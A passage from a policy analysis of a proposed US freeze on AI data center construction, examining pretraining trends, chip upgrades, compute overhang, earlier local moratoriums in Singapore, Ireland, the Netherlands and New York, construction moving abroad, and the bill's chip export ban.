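New data from OpenAI suggest that its models have begun to improve faster. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) reports the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, which OpenAI tested on the same sample of its own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026) analyzes these results for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

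A freeze would achieve less than the table suggests if better algorithms caused the acceleration, but more if OpenAI simply used far more chips, because a freeze would cut off the source of the improvement. Loss depends on both algorithms and chips, so the loss curve alone cannot show which was responsible. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks more efficient use of compute is a very large part of the recent speedup.

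*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, offers the less dramatic explanation that OpenAI had struggled for two years to make its pretraining runs larger. In this account, solving the problem in early 2026 let OpenAI apply two years of accumulated research at once and use compute it already had. This fits the timing, and OpenAI's president described the model released around then as the result of two years of research. If gw is right, the sevenfold rate is partly a one-time catch-up, and projecting it forward would be a mistake.

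The loss record also leaves out much of how models improve, because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. A company can therefore make a much better model without a better pretraining run, although reinforcement learning also uses compute. A freeze would give companies a strong reason to look for more gains of this kind.

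Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of discoveries in training methods as early as 2027. That would push algorithmic progress toward the top of the range during the years when a freeze might be in force.

### Newer chips and linked sites

The table is also based on the assumption that companies keep the chips they have. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill leaves unclear whether replacing chips would count as an "upgrade". If it did not, the stock of compute could keep growing inside existing buildings. The large site in Abilene, Texas, gets about 57 percent more compute from each megawatt than the one in New Carlisle, Indiana, because its chips are more efficient. If New Carlisle's operator could refit the site with hardware as efficient as Abilene's, its compute would rise by 57 percent without any more power.

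Across a whole fleet, the gain would come more gradually. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in 2025, assumes that chips become about 1.35 times as efficient each year. OpenAI's figures show a similar rise in its compute per watt, of about a third a year between 2023 and 2025. If swaps let the stock grow at that rate, the delay from a two-year freeze would fall from about twelve months to eight. A strict ban on swaps would therefore add about four months to the delay, a larger effect than the difference between threefold and fourfold growth in the stock would make.

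A rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips can do 50 percent more low-precision calculations per second than a rack of the earlier GB200s, but it moves data to and from memory at the same speed, according to the specifications in *Is a compute crunch coming?* Memory speed is usually what limits a model when it writes out an answer, so replacing GB200s with GB300s would help less with that than with other work. Older buildings may also need new cooling and wiring before they can take denser racks, and a court might well call that work an upgrade even if it allowed the new chips.

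Companies could also link distant sites to train one model. During training, chips repeatedly combine the corrections that each has calculated for the model. This is very fast within a building, but between cities the signals take longer and the cables carry less data. Developers can let each site work longer between exchanges, though this makes training somewhat less efficient. Linking sites would let a company use more of its chips in a single run, but it would not change the country's effective compute because it adds no chips.

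Companies would not need to do this right away. The largest training run with a public estimate, for SpaceXAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, according to Epoch AI. If Abilene's chips ran at a quarter of their peak speed, which is typical for training, the site could repeat that run in a little over three weeks. In 100 days, it could complete a run more than four times as large. The compute used in frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year, so a single existing site could keep up with the trend for most of a year beyond Grok 4. Developers may already have done larger runs without disclosing them, which would shorten that period.

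### Experiments need chips too

This section has so far assumed that algorithms would improve at the same rate with or without a freeze. That assumption probably understates how much a freeze would limit training, because researchers need compute to find out which ideas work. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent only about 10 percent of its research compute budget on the final training runs of released models and the rest on experiments and other research.

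Researchers now use inference as well. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling about every month. In a freeze, those agents would compete with the company's customers and training runs for chips.

Some improvements are also useful mainly when compute is growing. Patel and Han argue that new model designs have been most valuable for making larger amounts of compute usable, for example by preventing very large training runs from breaking down. If the stock of compute stopped growing, researchers would have less need for such work and fewer chances to test it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress."

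If a freeze halved the pace of algorithmic progress, a one-year freeze would cause a delay of about seven months instead of five, and a two-year freeze a delay of about seventeen months instead of twelve. No one has measured how strongly algorithmic progress depends on compute, so the halving is only an example.

The effect may be smaller. A freeze would stop research compute from growing but would not reduce it, and companies could increase it by moving chips from inference. Researchers can test many ideas about data on small models, as Patel and Han did. If compute became scarce, they would probably drop their least promising experiments first. The effect would grow over time, because researchers would need ever larger tests to confirm that their ideas still worked at the scale of the newest models.

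Final training runs use a small share of research compute, so a freeze would probably limit experiments before it limited the largest models. Suppose a company uses 10 percent of its research compute for final runs and 90 percent for everything else. It could make the final runs five times as large by cutting the rest to 50 percent, which would match about a year of normal growth in training runs. The company would give up nearly half of the work that leads to its next model, but it could still complete a record-breaking training run the year after Congress froze construction.

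### What happens when the freeze lifts

A freeze might also lead to a faster jump in AI capabilities once it ends. According to the compute overhang argument, algorithms would keep improving while construction stopped, and companies would then apply them to a large number of new chips in a short time.

In the first example, effective compute reaches 18 times its starting level after a two-year freeze. Without a freeze, it would reach 81 times that level after two years and 729 times after three. If companies stored all the chips they would have installed during the freeze, switched them on within a year of its end, and returned to their old division between training and inference, effective compute would grow about 40-fold in that year instead of ninefold. Anyone testing new models for dangerous abilities would face more than a year and a half of normal progress in twelve months.

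If gw's account is right, OpenAI's experience in 2026 may be a small example of the pattern that critics of a construction freeze fear. Although no law had caused a pause, the company's pretraining barely improved for a long time while its compute and ideas accumulated, and then it improved quickly.

The main reply is that companies probably would not store so many chips. The hardware for a one-gigawatt campus, worth about $30 billion, would lose value in storage. At the rate of progress in *Compute Forecast*, new chips would be about 1.8 times as efficient after two years. With no end date for the freeze, few companies would want to buy chips that might be obsolete before they could be used. Most would cancel or delay their orders, and chipmakers would then build fewer factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity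 in 2026, a plan that depends on continued orders. If TSMC cut back, the industry could not quickly recover the lost production, and the delay might last for years after the freeze ended.

Companies would also need data centers to house the chips. New campuses can take years to build, which would spread the jump over a longer period. But the owners of half-built sites could finish sooner, and developers could use the freeze to buy land and arrange power. The bill would probably not stop utilities from building power lines, so some sites might have electricity available on the day construction resumed. A freeze with a known end date would encourage more of this preparation than an open-ended one.

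Even if companies caught up completely after a freeze, they would normally only reach the point they would have reached without it. Until then, their models would be less capable than without the freeze, and governments would have more time to write rules and test safeguards. People who mainly fear that powerful AI will arrive too soon therefore have less reason to worry about an overhang than people who fear sudden change.

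A construction freeze could leave companies further ahead than they would have been without one. Lorica notes a concern from Anthropic that labs would use the time during a limit on pretraining to find better training methods, and a construction freeze would create a similar incentive. If a chip shortage pushed companies to put much more effort into algorithms, they could develop better methods than they otherwise would have and apply them to new hardware after the freeze. This is less likely because experiments also need compute, but it remains possible.

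Congress could reduce the risk by lifting the freeze gradually, for example by limiting how many megawatts each company could switch on in a year. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill has no such provision, so every company could start building again on the day the freeze ended.

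## What earlier freezes did to construction

Several governments have already paused data center construction, and their experience gives some idea of what a national freeze would do. None went as far as the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill. Most let companies finish projects that already had permission, and all left places nearby where companies could still build.

| Place | Start | Size threshold | What could go ahead | How it ended |
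|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2019 | None published | Projects approved earlier | Small competitive awards from 2022 |
| Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer | July 2019 | None | Projects with permits | Stricter zoning after a year |
| Dublin area | November 2021 | None | Sites with signed grid contracts | New power supply rules, December 2025 |
| Netherlands | February 2022 | 70 megawatts and 10 hectares | Sites in two northern municipalities | Became a permanent rule |
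| New York State | July 2026 | 50 megawatts | Sites with complete state applications; research and medical sites | Still in force |

### Singapore and its neighbors

In 2019, Singapore's government stopped releasing state land for data centers and stopped approving new ones on other industrial land, because it was worried about land and electricity. It said little about this in public at first. Data centers used about 7 percent of the country's electricity in 2020.

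Companies that already had approvals kept building during Singapore's freeze. In roughly the five years to 2020, the government had approved 14 data centers on state industrial land, with a combined capacity of 768 megawatts. Meta kept working on an 11-story, 150-megawatt building announced in 2018. Singapore's total capacity therefore grew during the freeze, and it passed 1,400 megawatts by 2024. Companies without an approval had to compete for the little vacant space, and rents rose.

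The government announced in January 2022 that it would lift the freeze. It held a contest for efficient designs instead of returning to the old system, and in 2023 it awarded about 80 megawatts to four winners, roughly half of what it used to approve in a single year.

Opponents of a moratorium often cite construction in Singapore's neighbors. Purser argues in Asterisk that the region's construction "continued regardless", and points to the billions that Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The sharpest growth was in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. It had almost no data centers in 2019. By 2024, industry estimates put its capacity at about 1,600 megawatts, but that figure includes projects under construction and some that were only planned.

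Some of this was certainly displaced from Singapore. The Chinese operator GDS bought land in Johor during the freeze and marketed it to customers who wanted to be near Singapore. But a rough calculation suggests that displacement explains only part of the boom. At the old pace of about 150 megawatts a year, a three-year freeze would have blocked about 450 megawatts. If all of that had gone to Johor, it would make up a little over a quarter of the 1,600. The share could be higher, because Singapore might have approved data centers faster once demand for AI took off. It could also be lower, because some of the blocked projects probably went to other countries or were never built.

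The timing also weakens Purser's example. The largest American commitments to Malaysia came in 2023 and 2024, after the freeze formally ended, when companies were looking almost everywhere for cheap land and power for AI. Singapore was still rationing new capacity, which must have helped Johor, but Singapore is too small to have met all of that demand under any policy.

Much of Indonesia's growth would have happened anyway. Google and Amazon opened clusters of data centers around Jakarta in 2020 and 2021, but they had announced both by spring 2019. Indonesia also has more than 270 million people to serve. The Indonesian island of Batam, a short ferry ride from Singapore, is a likelier place to find displaced projects.

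### Dublin's limits on grid connections

Ireland restricted new data centers through grid connections, without ever banning their construction. In November 2021, its energy regulator told the grid operators to judge each new application by whether the local grid was short of power, whether the site could generate its own, and whether it could cut its demand when asked. Greater Dublin was short of power, so the operator EirGrid in effect stopped offering connections there and indicated that this would last until about 2028.

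Irish data centers with signed contracts kept their connections, and EirGrid had already contracted for about 1,800 megawatts. Many of these sites were unbuilt or only partly full. Ireland's Central Statistics Office publishes the metered electricity use of data centers, which makes this the best-measured of the earlier freezes. Data centers' consumption rose by 31 percent in 2022, 20 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024. Over those three years, their share of the country's metered electricity rose from 14 to 22 percent.

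Ireland's limits appear to have worked, but slowly. The yearly increase in data centers' electricity use fell by about half, from roughly 1.2 terawatt-hours in 2022 to 0.6 in 2024, while data center construction was speeding up in much of the world. Electricity use can grow without new capacity, because an existing building draws more power as its owner fills it with servers. Even so, the limits had hardly any visible effect after a year.

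It is harder to say where the blocked projects went. Some developers stayed in Ireland and asked for gas connections to run their own power plants. Others may have chosen Frankfurt, Madrid or Milan, but those markets were growing quickly anyway. In August 2024, South Dublin's council refused Google permission for a new data center, partly because the grid lacked capacity for it.

The regulator replaced the limits in December 2025. New data centers must now provide generation or batteries, on site or nearby, to match the power they request from the grid. After a six-year transition period, they must also meet 80 percent of their yearly demand with additional Irish renewable energy. Companies can therefore build near Dublin again, but at a higher cost than before.

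### Amsterdam and the Dutch national rule

In July 2019, Amsterdam and the neighboring municipality of Haarlemmermeer stopped accepting new data centers for a year. They had complained that data centers took up scarce land and grid capacity. When the year ended, Amsterdam allowed construction only in certain districts, set a strict standard for energy efficiency and limited total growth until 2030.

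A one-year freeze was unlikely to show up clearly in the statistics, because data centers take several years to plan and build. Their share of Dutch electricity use rose from about 2.8 percent in 2020 to 3.3 percent in 2021, mostly because of sites approved before the freeze. The limits that followed probably held back building in the city more than the freeze did.

The national restriction of February 2022 applied only to very large sites, at least 70 megawatts on more than 10 hectares. It exempted Eemshaven and Middenmeer, two areas in the north where Google and Microsoft already had large campuses. It was supposed to last nine months while the government wrote a permanent rule, which kept the same thresholds and exemptions.

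This restriction came two months after the town council of Zeewolde, a farming town, had approved the zoning for a huge Meta data center, though people sometimes credit it with stopping the project. Meta gave up in the summer of 2022, after the Dutch Senate had objected to selling the company state-owned land and opponents of the project had won the local election. Meta had announced another data center in Talavera de la Reina, Spain, in March 2022, the same month that it suspended the Dutch project. It had probably wanted both rather than moving the project to Spain, because a company can't choose and plan a site that size in a few weeks.

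### Maine, Denver and Seattle

Maine came close to enacting the first statewide freeze in the United States. Its House approved the bill, LD 307, on April 6, 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026). The bill would have paused data centers above 20 megawatts for about 18 months while a council studied their effects. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it later that month over a single project in Jay, a town that had struggled since its mill closed.

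Maine legislators could not override the veto, but the state ended its tax incentives for data centers and set up an advisory council, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026). Ending the incentives may discourage as much building as the freeze would have, because the change has no end date and affects companies that could easily choose another state.

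Purser attributes Denver's February 2026 moratorium to ordinary concerns about land use and electricity rather than to fear of advanced AI. A city freeze can address concerns about land use more easily than those about electricity. In neighboring Aurora, QTS has been building a large data center campus that relies on the same electric utility as Denver. A project that moved from Denver to Aurora would no longer take up Denver's land, but it would strain the shared grid about as much.

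Seattle passed a one-year moratorium around mid-2026, after four companies asked the city's electric utility about building five large data centers. The council then approved higher electricity rates for new data centers, to take effect when the moratorium ends, according to Axios' *Seattle data center ban mirrors wider AI backlash*. The city had used the pause for its stated purpose within weeks. The companies had only inquired about the five sites, so they had little to lose by looking elsewhere.

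Some of the obvious alternatives to Seattle in Washington State were also restricting data centers. Spokane and Federal Way adopted one-year bans, Pasco adopted a six-month ban, and Tacoma officials pointed out that the city's code did not allow data centers at all. Local freezes can reinforce one another. A developer turned away by Seattle would have to look farther than the next town, although it could still choose a rural county or another state.

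Developers facing local moratoriums have had plenty of other places in the country to build. Brookings predicted in July 2026 that these moratoriums would not slow the national momentum of projects already under way. Census Bureau figures support that so far, since spending on data center construction in October was almost double that of a year earlier. The figures might change in a year or two, because much of the October spending was on sites approved before the moratoriums.

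### New York since July 2026

New York's executive order, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on July 14, 2026, was the first statewide freeze. It pauses only certain state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. The order does not affect local zoning or building permits, as Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) explains, so a project that needs no discretionary state permit can go ahead.

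The pause covers expansions as well as new sites, unless the state had already accepted the developer's application as complete. MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* lists exemptions for facilities used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. Those exempt include Empire AI, a partly state-funded computing consortium of New York universities. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill has no such exemptions.

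The amount of construction at stake in New York is uncertain. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) reports that nearly 12 gigawatts of requests were waiting for grid connections in May, more than 8 of which had arrived in 2025. Developers often apply in several places and build in one, so most of that capacity would probably never have been built in New York. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Hochul Signs Moratorium on Data Center Permitting* (2026) put the number of large projects on hold at about 20. The state also had less construction to lose than some others because it had not attracted the biggest data centers before the freeze, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026).

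Within two days, President Trump demanded that Hochul reverse the decision, and she refused (Stan, 2026, *Trump calls New York's data centre pause a 'terrible decision'*). By early December, no developer appeared to have sued to overturn the order or announced that it was moving a New York project to another state because of it. Several were preparing to build once the order ends.

Stream Data Centers is buying land at an industrial park in Genesee County, New York, where a $19.4 billion data center is planned. Just after Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's moratorium order, the chief executive of the seller, Plug Power, said the $142 million sale would go ahead, with a final deadline in March 2027 (Ashley, 2026, *Plug Power announces land sale to Stream Data Centers*). Asked about the Genesee County project, one of Hochul's staff told Axios that the order should affect any project that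 still needs discretionary state permits (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order*, 2026). A state white paper is due on February 12, so Stream may know what rules to expect before it has to pay (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause Under Executive Order*).

TeraWulf has redesigned its proposed data center beside Cayuga Lake in the town of Lansing instead of leaving. The project would have a capacity of up to 300 megawatts. In November the company replaced its plan for four buildings with a plan for a single building about 42 percent smaller than the four combined. It says the air-cooled system would not take cooling water from the lake or discharge any into it. That may reduce the number of state permits the project needs. The Cornell Daily Sun listed the project among those on hold, but in readMedia's *VICTORY*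 (2026), local opponents called its status unclear.

The town of Lansing may be a bigger obstacle to TeraWulf's Cayuga Lake data center than the state. Its board voted 3–2 in November to ban data centers, but landowners filed a protest that could raise the number of votes required to four (*Lansing residents press TeraWulf on Cayuga Lake data center*, 2026). A TeraWulf subsidiary has also taken the town to court over public records and open meetings, not over the ban or the governor's order (*TeraWulf takes Lansing to court over records requests*, 2026). Galaxy's *N.Y. Data Center Freeze Tests State's Leverage With Developers* reports that some developers in Texas have sued over local moratoriums. Galaxy owns a data center campus in Texas and has an interest in the outcome.

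East Fishkill, in the Hudson Valley, faced a proposal for a one-gigawatt site, and its town board unanimously adopted its own three-year moratorium. If the moratorium stands, it will block the site long after Hochul's pause is due to end (*Hochul highlights data center permit pause, plans to protect utility customers*, 2026).

Hochul has said the pause would last up to a year, but Foley & Lardner note that the order has no fixed end date. Her regulators are working on rules that would make data centers supply their own energy or pay extra for power from the grid. Supporters of the freeze now want a longer and broader review. In the New York State Senate's *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment* (2026), 56 legislators requested more time and public hearings. The environmental law group Earthjustice wants a second technical conference because the first, in October, dealt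 mostly with fossil fuels (readMedia, *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul*, 2026). If regulators agree, they will find it harder to finish by July 2027, and the governor could leave the pause in place.

The legislature has also passed its own bill, which would pause state permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more for one year and create separate electricity and water rates for them. It would exempt projects that had already begun construction, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium*. Both chambers approved the bill in June, but it had not yet reached Hochul on December 2, when supporters rallied for her to sign it (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*).

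### How a national freeze would differ

Capacity kept growing during the earlier freezes in Singapore and Ireland because builders could finish projects they had already started. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, as written, would also stop projects already under way, so its effect on new capacity would be almost immediate.

If Congress exempted projects already under way, to avoid compensation claims or to win votes, a national freeze would look much more like Ireland's. Because large sites can take years to finish, a two-year freeze with that exemption could be nearly over before total compute stopped growing. It would delay frontier training by much less than the twelve months estimated for a complete halt. Companies would also have a strong reason to break ground on as many sites as possible while Congress debated the bill.

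Earlier freezes are a poor guide to how much leakage a national moratorium would cause, meaning the share of blocked construction that companies would build elsewhere. A developer turned away by Denver can try Aurora, and one turned away by New York can try Pennsylvania or Ohio, where the laws, currency and suppliers are much the same. Moving is cheapest before construction begins, when a developer may have spent money only on plans and an option to buy land. City and state freezes mostly stop projects at that stage, so leakage between states is probably high, although nobody has measured it.

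A national freeze would rule out every alternative site in the United States at once, and the country has most of the world's AI compute. Johor took about five years to reach 1,600 megawatts, including sites that were only planned, and that is less than the capacity of two large American campuses. A small market's neighbors can build the data centers it turns away, but other countries would need far more power, chips and construction workers to do the same for the United States. The bill would also restrict exports of the chips.

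Singapore, Dublin and Amsterdam mainly attracted data centers that serve nearby customers or connect to major internet exchanges, which limited how far those projects could move. A company training an AI model can put the chips almost anywhere with enough electricity, because no customer is waiting for a response. Training should therefore be easier to move to another state, or abroad where export rules allow it, than the cloud services that the earlier freezes displaced.

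The officials who imposed the earlier freezes could usually end them by writing new rules themselves. Seattle's council took weeks to set new electricity rates, while Ireland's regulator took four years to settle its policy. The federal bill would require Congress to agree on AI safety, jobs and the climate as well as electricity before the freeze could end, so the speed with which some local freezes ended is little guide to how long a national one would last.

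A national freeze would probably face at least as much pressure for exemptions as earlier freezes did. Maine's bill failed over one project in a former mill town, the Dutch government exempted the two areas where the largest companies had already built, and New York exempted a computing consortium that it helps to fund. A national freeze would stop half-built campuses in many states at once, and senators from those states could press for exemptions.

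## How much construction would move abroad

Companies that could not build AI data centers in the United States would look to build them in other countries. Leakage is the share of blocked construction that moves abroad. If Congress blocked 10 gigawatts of data centers and companies responded by building 4 gigawatts abroad, leakage would be 40 percent and worldwide construction would fall by 6 gigawatts. Foreign sites that companies would have built anyway do not count as leakage.

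Leakage matters a great deal to people who want to slow AI, but hardly at all to people who want to protect an aquifer in Arizona. An American company could train the same model in Abu Dhabi, and a data center there would take no water from the aquifer.

### How leakage shortens the delay

The estimate that a two-year freeze would delay frontier training by about twelve months assumed that no construction would move abroad, that algorithms improve 1.9-fold a year, and that the stock of chips would otherwise triple every year. Without a freeze, the stock would reach nine times its starting size after two years, so the freeze would block additions equal to eight times the starting stock. If a tenth of those additions went abroad, the stock would still grow to 1.8 times its starting size.

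With L for leakage, and the other letters as before (T for the length of the freeze, S and A for the yearly growth of the stock and of algorithmic efficiency, R for the one-time increase in the training share), the formula becomes:

Delay in years = (T × ln S − ln(1 + L × (Sᵀ − 1)) − ln R) ÷ (ln S + ln A)

| Leakage | Stock after two years (start = 1) | Delay if the training share rises by half | Delay if the training share stays the same |
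|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 12 months | 15 months |
| 10% | 1.8 | 8 months | 11 months |
| 25% | 3 | 5 months | 8 months |
| 40% | 4.2 | 2 months | 5 months |
| 70% | 6.6 | none | 2 months |

Even 10 percent leakage would take about four months off the delay, because companies plan to add so much compute that a small part of it is large compared with what they already have. The last column probably becomes more realistic as leakage rises, because a company that can build abroad has less reason to take chips away from its customers.

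The calculation treats a chip abroad as equal to a chip at home. This is roughly right even if companies refuse to train their best models overseas, because they could handle customers' requests at foreign sites and use the American chips this frees up for training.

### What it would cost to build elsewhere

*The Compute Coalition*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, compares the value of the same 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026). Under the paper's assumptions, listed in an appendix, the site uses Nvidia's GB200 chips, runs for twelve years and replaces its chips every four (Carnegie Endowment 2026). Customers use the chips 70 percent of the time and initially pay $10 an hour for each. Revenue is the same in every country, so differences between countries come from costs, taxes and construction time.

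Construction time is the most important difference between locations. In the model, a project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. A one-year delay costs an American site about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value of roughly $10 billion. Doubling the price of electricity costs it about $441 million. Other differences between locations matter fairly little, because computing equipment accounts for about 80 percent of the upfront cost and sells for similar prices everywhere.

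A freeze would delay construction for an unknown length of time. In the model, a data center in the UAE is worth 3.5 percent more than one in the United States in peacetime and 7.8 percent less in a long war with Iran. Even that 7.8 percent loss is only about what a company would lose by waiting a year and a half to build at home. If companies expected the freeze to last longer than that, most would want to move.

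Finding room abroad would be harder. Even in the UAE, a site approved on the day the freeze began would take 22 months to open and, in the model, another year to come fully online. Leakage during a two-year freeze would therefore have to come mostly from companies enlarging foreign projects already under way or finishing them sooner. The model also covers only one typical 100-megawatt project. It leaves out competition among dozens of companies for the same grid connections, and a site of that size is too small for frontier training.

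A two-year freeze would block roughly 24 gigawatts of AI data center construction in the United States. AI data centers worldwide probably used around 20 gigawatts at the end of 2025, judging by the number of chips in operation and the power that large sites need. The Carnegie Endowment cites an Epoch AI estimate that they will use more than 100 gigawatts by 2030. That implies about 16 gigawatts of new capacity a year, of which the United States would normally build about 12.

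*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts about 31 gigawatts of data centers of every kind outside the United States and China. Other countries would have to add more than three quarters of that capacity in two years to replace everything the freeze blocked.

Equipment would be scarce at first. GE Vernova, one of the largest makers of gas turbines, has sold out through 2028, and large transformers can take years to arrive. But a freeze would leave American developers with turbines, transformers and chips they could not use, and some could go to foreign sites. Money would be less of a problem, because the largest technology companies can pay for construction from their cash flow and Gulf governments are eager to invest.

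Companies would also have to trust the host country. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes risks that can be missing from a financial model, though it does not estimate costs or timelines. Spies could steal an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. A foreign court could order a company to hand over data. A host government could also use its control over the site as leverage in a diplomatic dispute, and moving a large data center out of the country would be slow and expensive.

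### The likeliest destinations

The UAE builds quickly because officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve data centers first. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* cites the gigawatt site OpenAI announced there in 2025 as an example of where blocked projects could move.

The Gulf has become much riskier since then. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. Brookings reports that the attacks cut off power and set off fire suppression systems, which caused water damage. In April, Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a video that threatened further attacks and showed OpenAI's site from above, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage.

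Saudi Arabia has similar advantages and risks, though it is not in the Carnegie model. Purser reports in Asterisk that Saudi Arabia set aside $40 billion for AI. She also cites a projection that data center capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1 gigawatt to 3.3 gigawatts in five years. That growth is fast, but the United States would normally add about the same amount of capacity in two or three months.

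Electricity supply would limit how much construction could move to the Gulf even in peacetime. The Gulf countries generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023. Replacing one year of American construction would mean running 12 gigawatts of data centers, which would use about 105 terawatt-hours a year, or about an eighth of that total.

Canada would be a safer choice, with plentiful hydroelectric power and a long border with the United States. It ranks fourth in the Carnegie model, just behind Finland. Canada, Finland and India all overtake the United States in the model if American projects take a year longer. India offers foreign operators a twenty-year tax holiday, but building there can be slow. The American company Colt took six years to open a 100-megawatt site in Mumbai after buying the land.

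Much of Europe would be even slower. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers appear to have less compute combined than New Carlisle, the Indiana site that Anthropic uses.

Southeast Asia has taken in displaced projects before, as Johor in Malaysia took some of the projects that Singapore turned away. But Everlyn and colleagues count only about 15 gigawatts of data centers in the Asia-Pacific region outside China. Southeast Asia has only part of that capacity and could not expand it fast enough to absorb most of what the United States would stop building.

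If all these countries together added 3 to 6 gigawatts in two years beyond what is already planned, leakage would be about 12 to 25 percent, and the delay to frontier training would fall from twelve months to between five and eight. Even 3 gigawatts is more than the projected five-year increase for the Middle East. These are only rough guesses, but construction abroad would have to be much faster than this to cancel out a two-year freeze.

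Leakage would keep rising after that as sites begun in response to the freeze opened. Without limits on chip exports, a freeze of four or five years could mostly move compute abroad rather than reduce it.

### The export ban in section 4

The sponsors tried to prevent relocation through section 4 of the U.S. Senate text, which would require the Commerce Department to ban shipments of "computing infrastructure hardware" to any country that lacks laws "comparable" to the ones Congress must pass before construction can resume. The ban would apply to hardware for AI data centers and to hardware for training or running AI models at scale outside those centers. It would cover exports from the United States, shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers to a new user within a foreign country.

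No country would qualify today. China may come closest on safety reviews, because it requires companies to complete a security assessment and register many public chatbots before launch. But it does not give communities a veto over data centers or guarantee union jobs on them. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the models' risks, but not to get government approval before release. The UAE and Saudi Arabia do not allow independent trade unions.

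Many governments are also moving away from the bill's condition that data centers receive no subsidies. India's tax holiday would probably violate this condition, as would the discounted electricity that Britain promises in its "AI Growth Zones". The EU plans to support up to five large AI data centers.

The United States would not qualify either, because Congress has not passed the laws that foreign governments would have to match. The bill does not define "comparable" or set up a way to apply for approval, so the commerce secretary would have great discretion. The secretary could demand every item on the list or accept a good safety law and some labor protections.

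A foreign country could qualify for chip exports without stopping its own data center construction. If Canada passed comparable laws first, American companies could ship chips there and build as much as Canada allowed while construction at home remained illegal. That would give other countries a reason to adopt the safeguards, but it would also let construction move abroad again.

The export ban could also outlast the freeze. The termination clause the bill requires would apply only to the freeze in section 3. The export ban in section 4 has no end date, so shipments to countries without comparable laws would remain illegal until Congress repealed it.

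Some of the bill's wording is careless. It defines an AI data center only for the purposes of section 3 ("in this section"), which leaves the term undefined in section 4, though a court would probably apply the same definition there. The hardware definition includes all "products containing integrated circuits", which, taken literally, covers a cooling pump with a microchip in its controls. Courts might read it more narrowly, since the examples that follow are computers, networking equipment and data storage.

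### Chips that go straight from Taiwan

Manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's trade data. A company can ship a server from Taiwan to Malaysia without it entering the United States, so a ban that applied only to goods leaving American ports would not cover that shipment.

The Commerce Department can still control such a server through the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign-made products whose manufacturers used certain American technology, software or equipment. Almost every advanced chip qualifies, because engineers design it with American software and factories make it partly with American machines. In 2020, the department used the rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

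The department decides which products, destinations and buyers the rule covers. For AI chips, it has concentrated on China and other countries that worry American officials. The Biden administration tried to extend licensing to most of the world in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped the plan.

The bill's wording probably covers shipments from Taiwan, though this could be disputed. It bans "reexport", a term taken from the 2018 export control law, which defines it to include shipments between two foreign countries. However, that definition applies to items that the United States already controls, and the bill does not mention the foreign direct product rule. A secretary who supported the freeze could extend the rule to every country without comparable laws. A secretary who opposed the freeze could apply the ban only to chips the rule already covers, which would still allow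 shipments to much of the world.

Congress could make clear in one sentence that the export ban covers foreign-made hardware produced with American technology. Without that sentence, a company might lawfully ship chips from Taiwan to a new data center in Malaysia, and the ban would do little to keep construction from moving abroad.

The ban also covers only hardware, so American companies could still rent chips already abroad. About 18 percent of the AI compute that countries have acquired since 2022 is outside the United States and China, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Renting all of it would increase the compute available to American companies by a quarter, but only once. The Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to American technology in November 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls*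 (2026), so officials have begun to regulate access as well as hardware.

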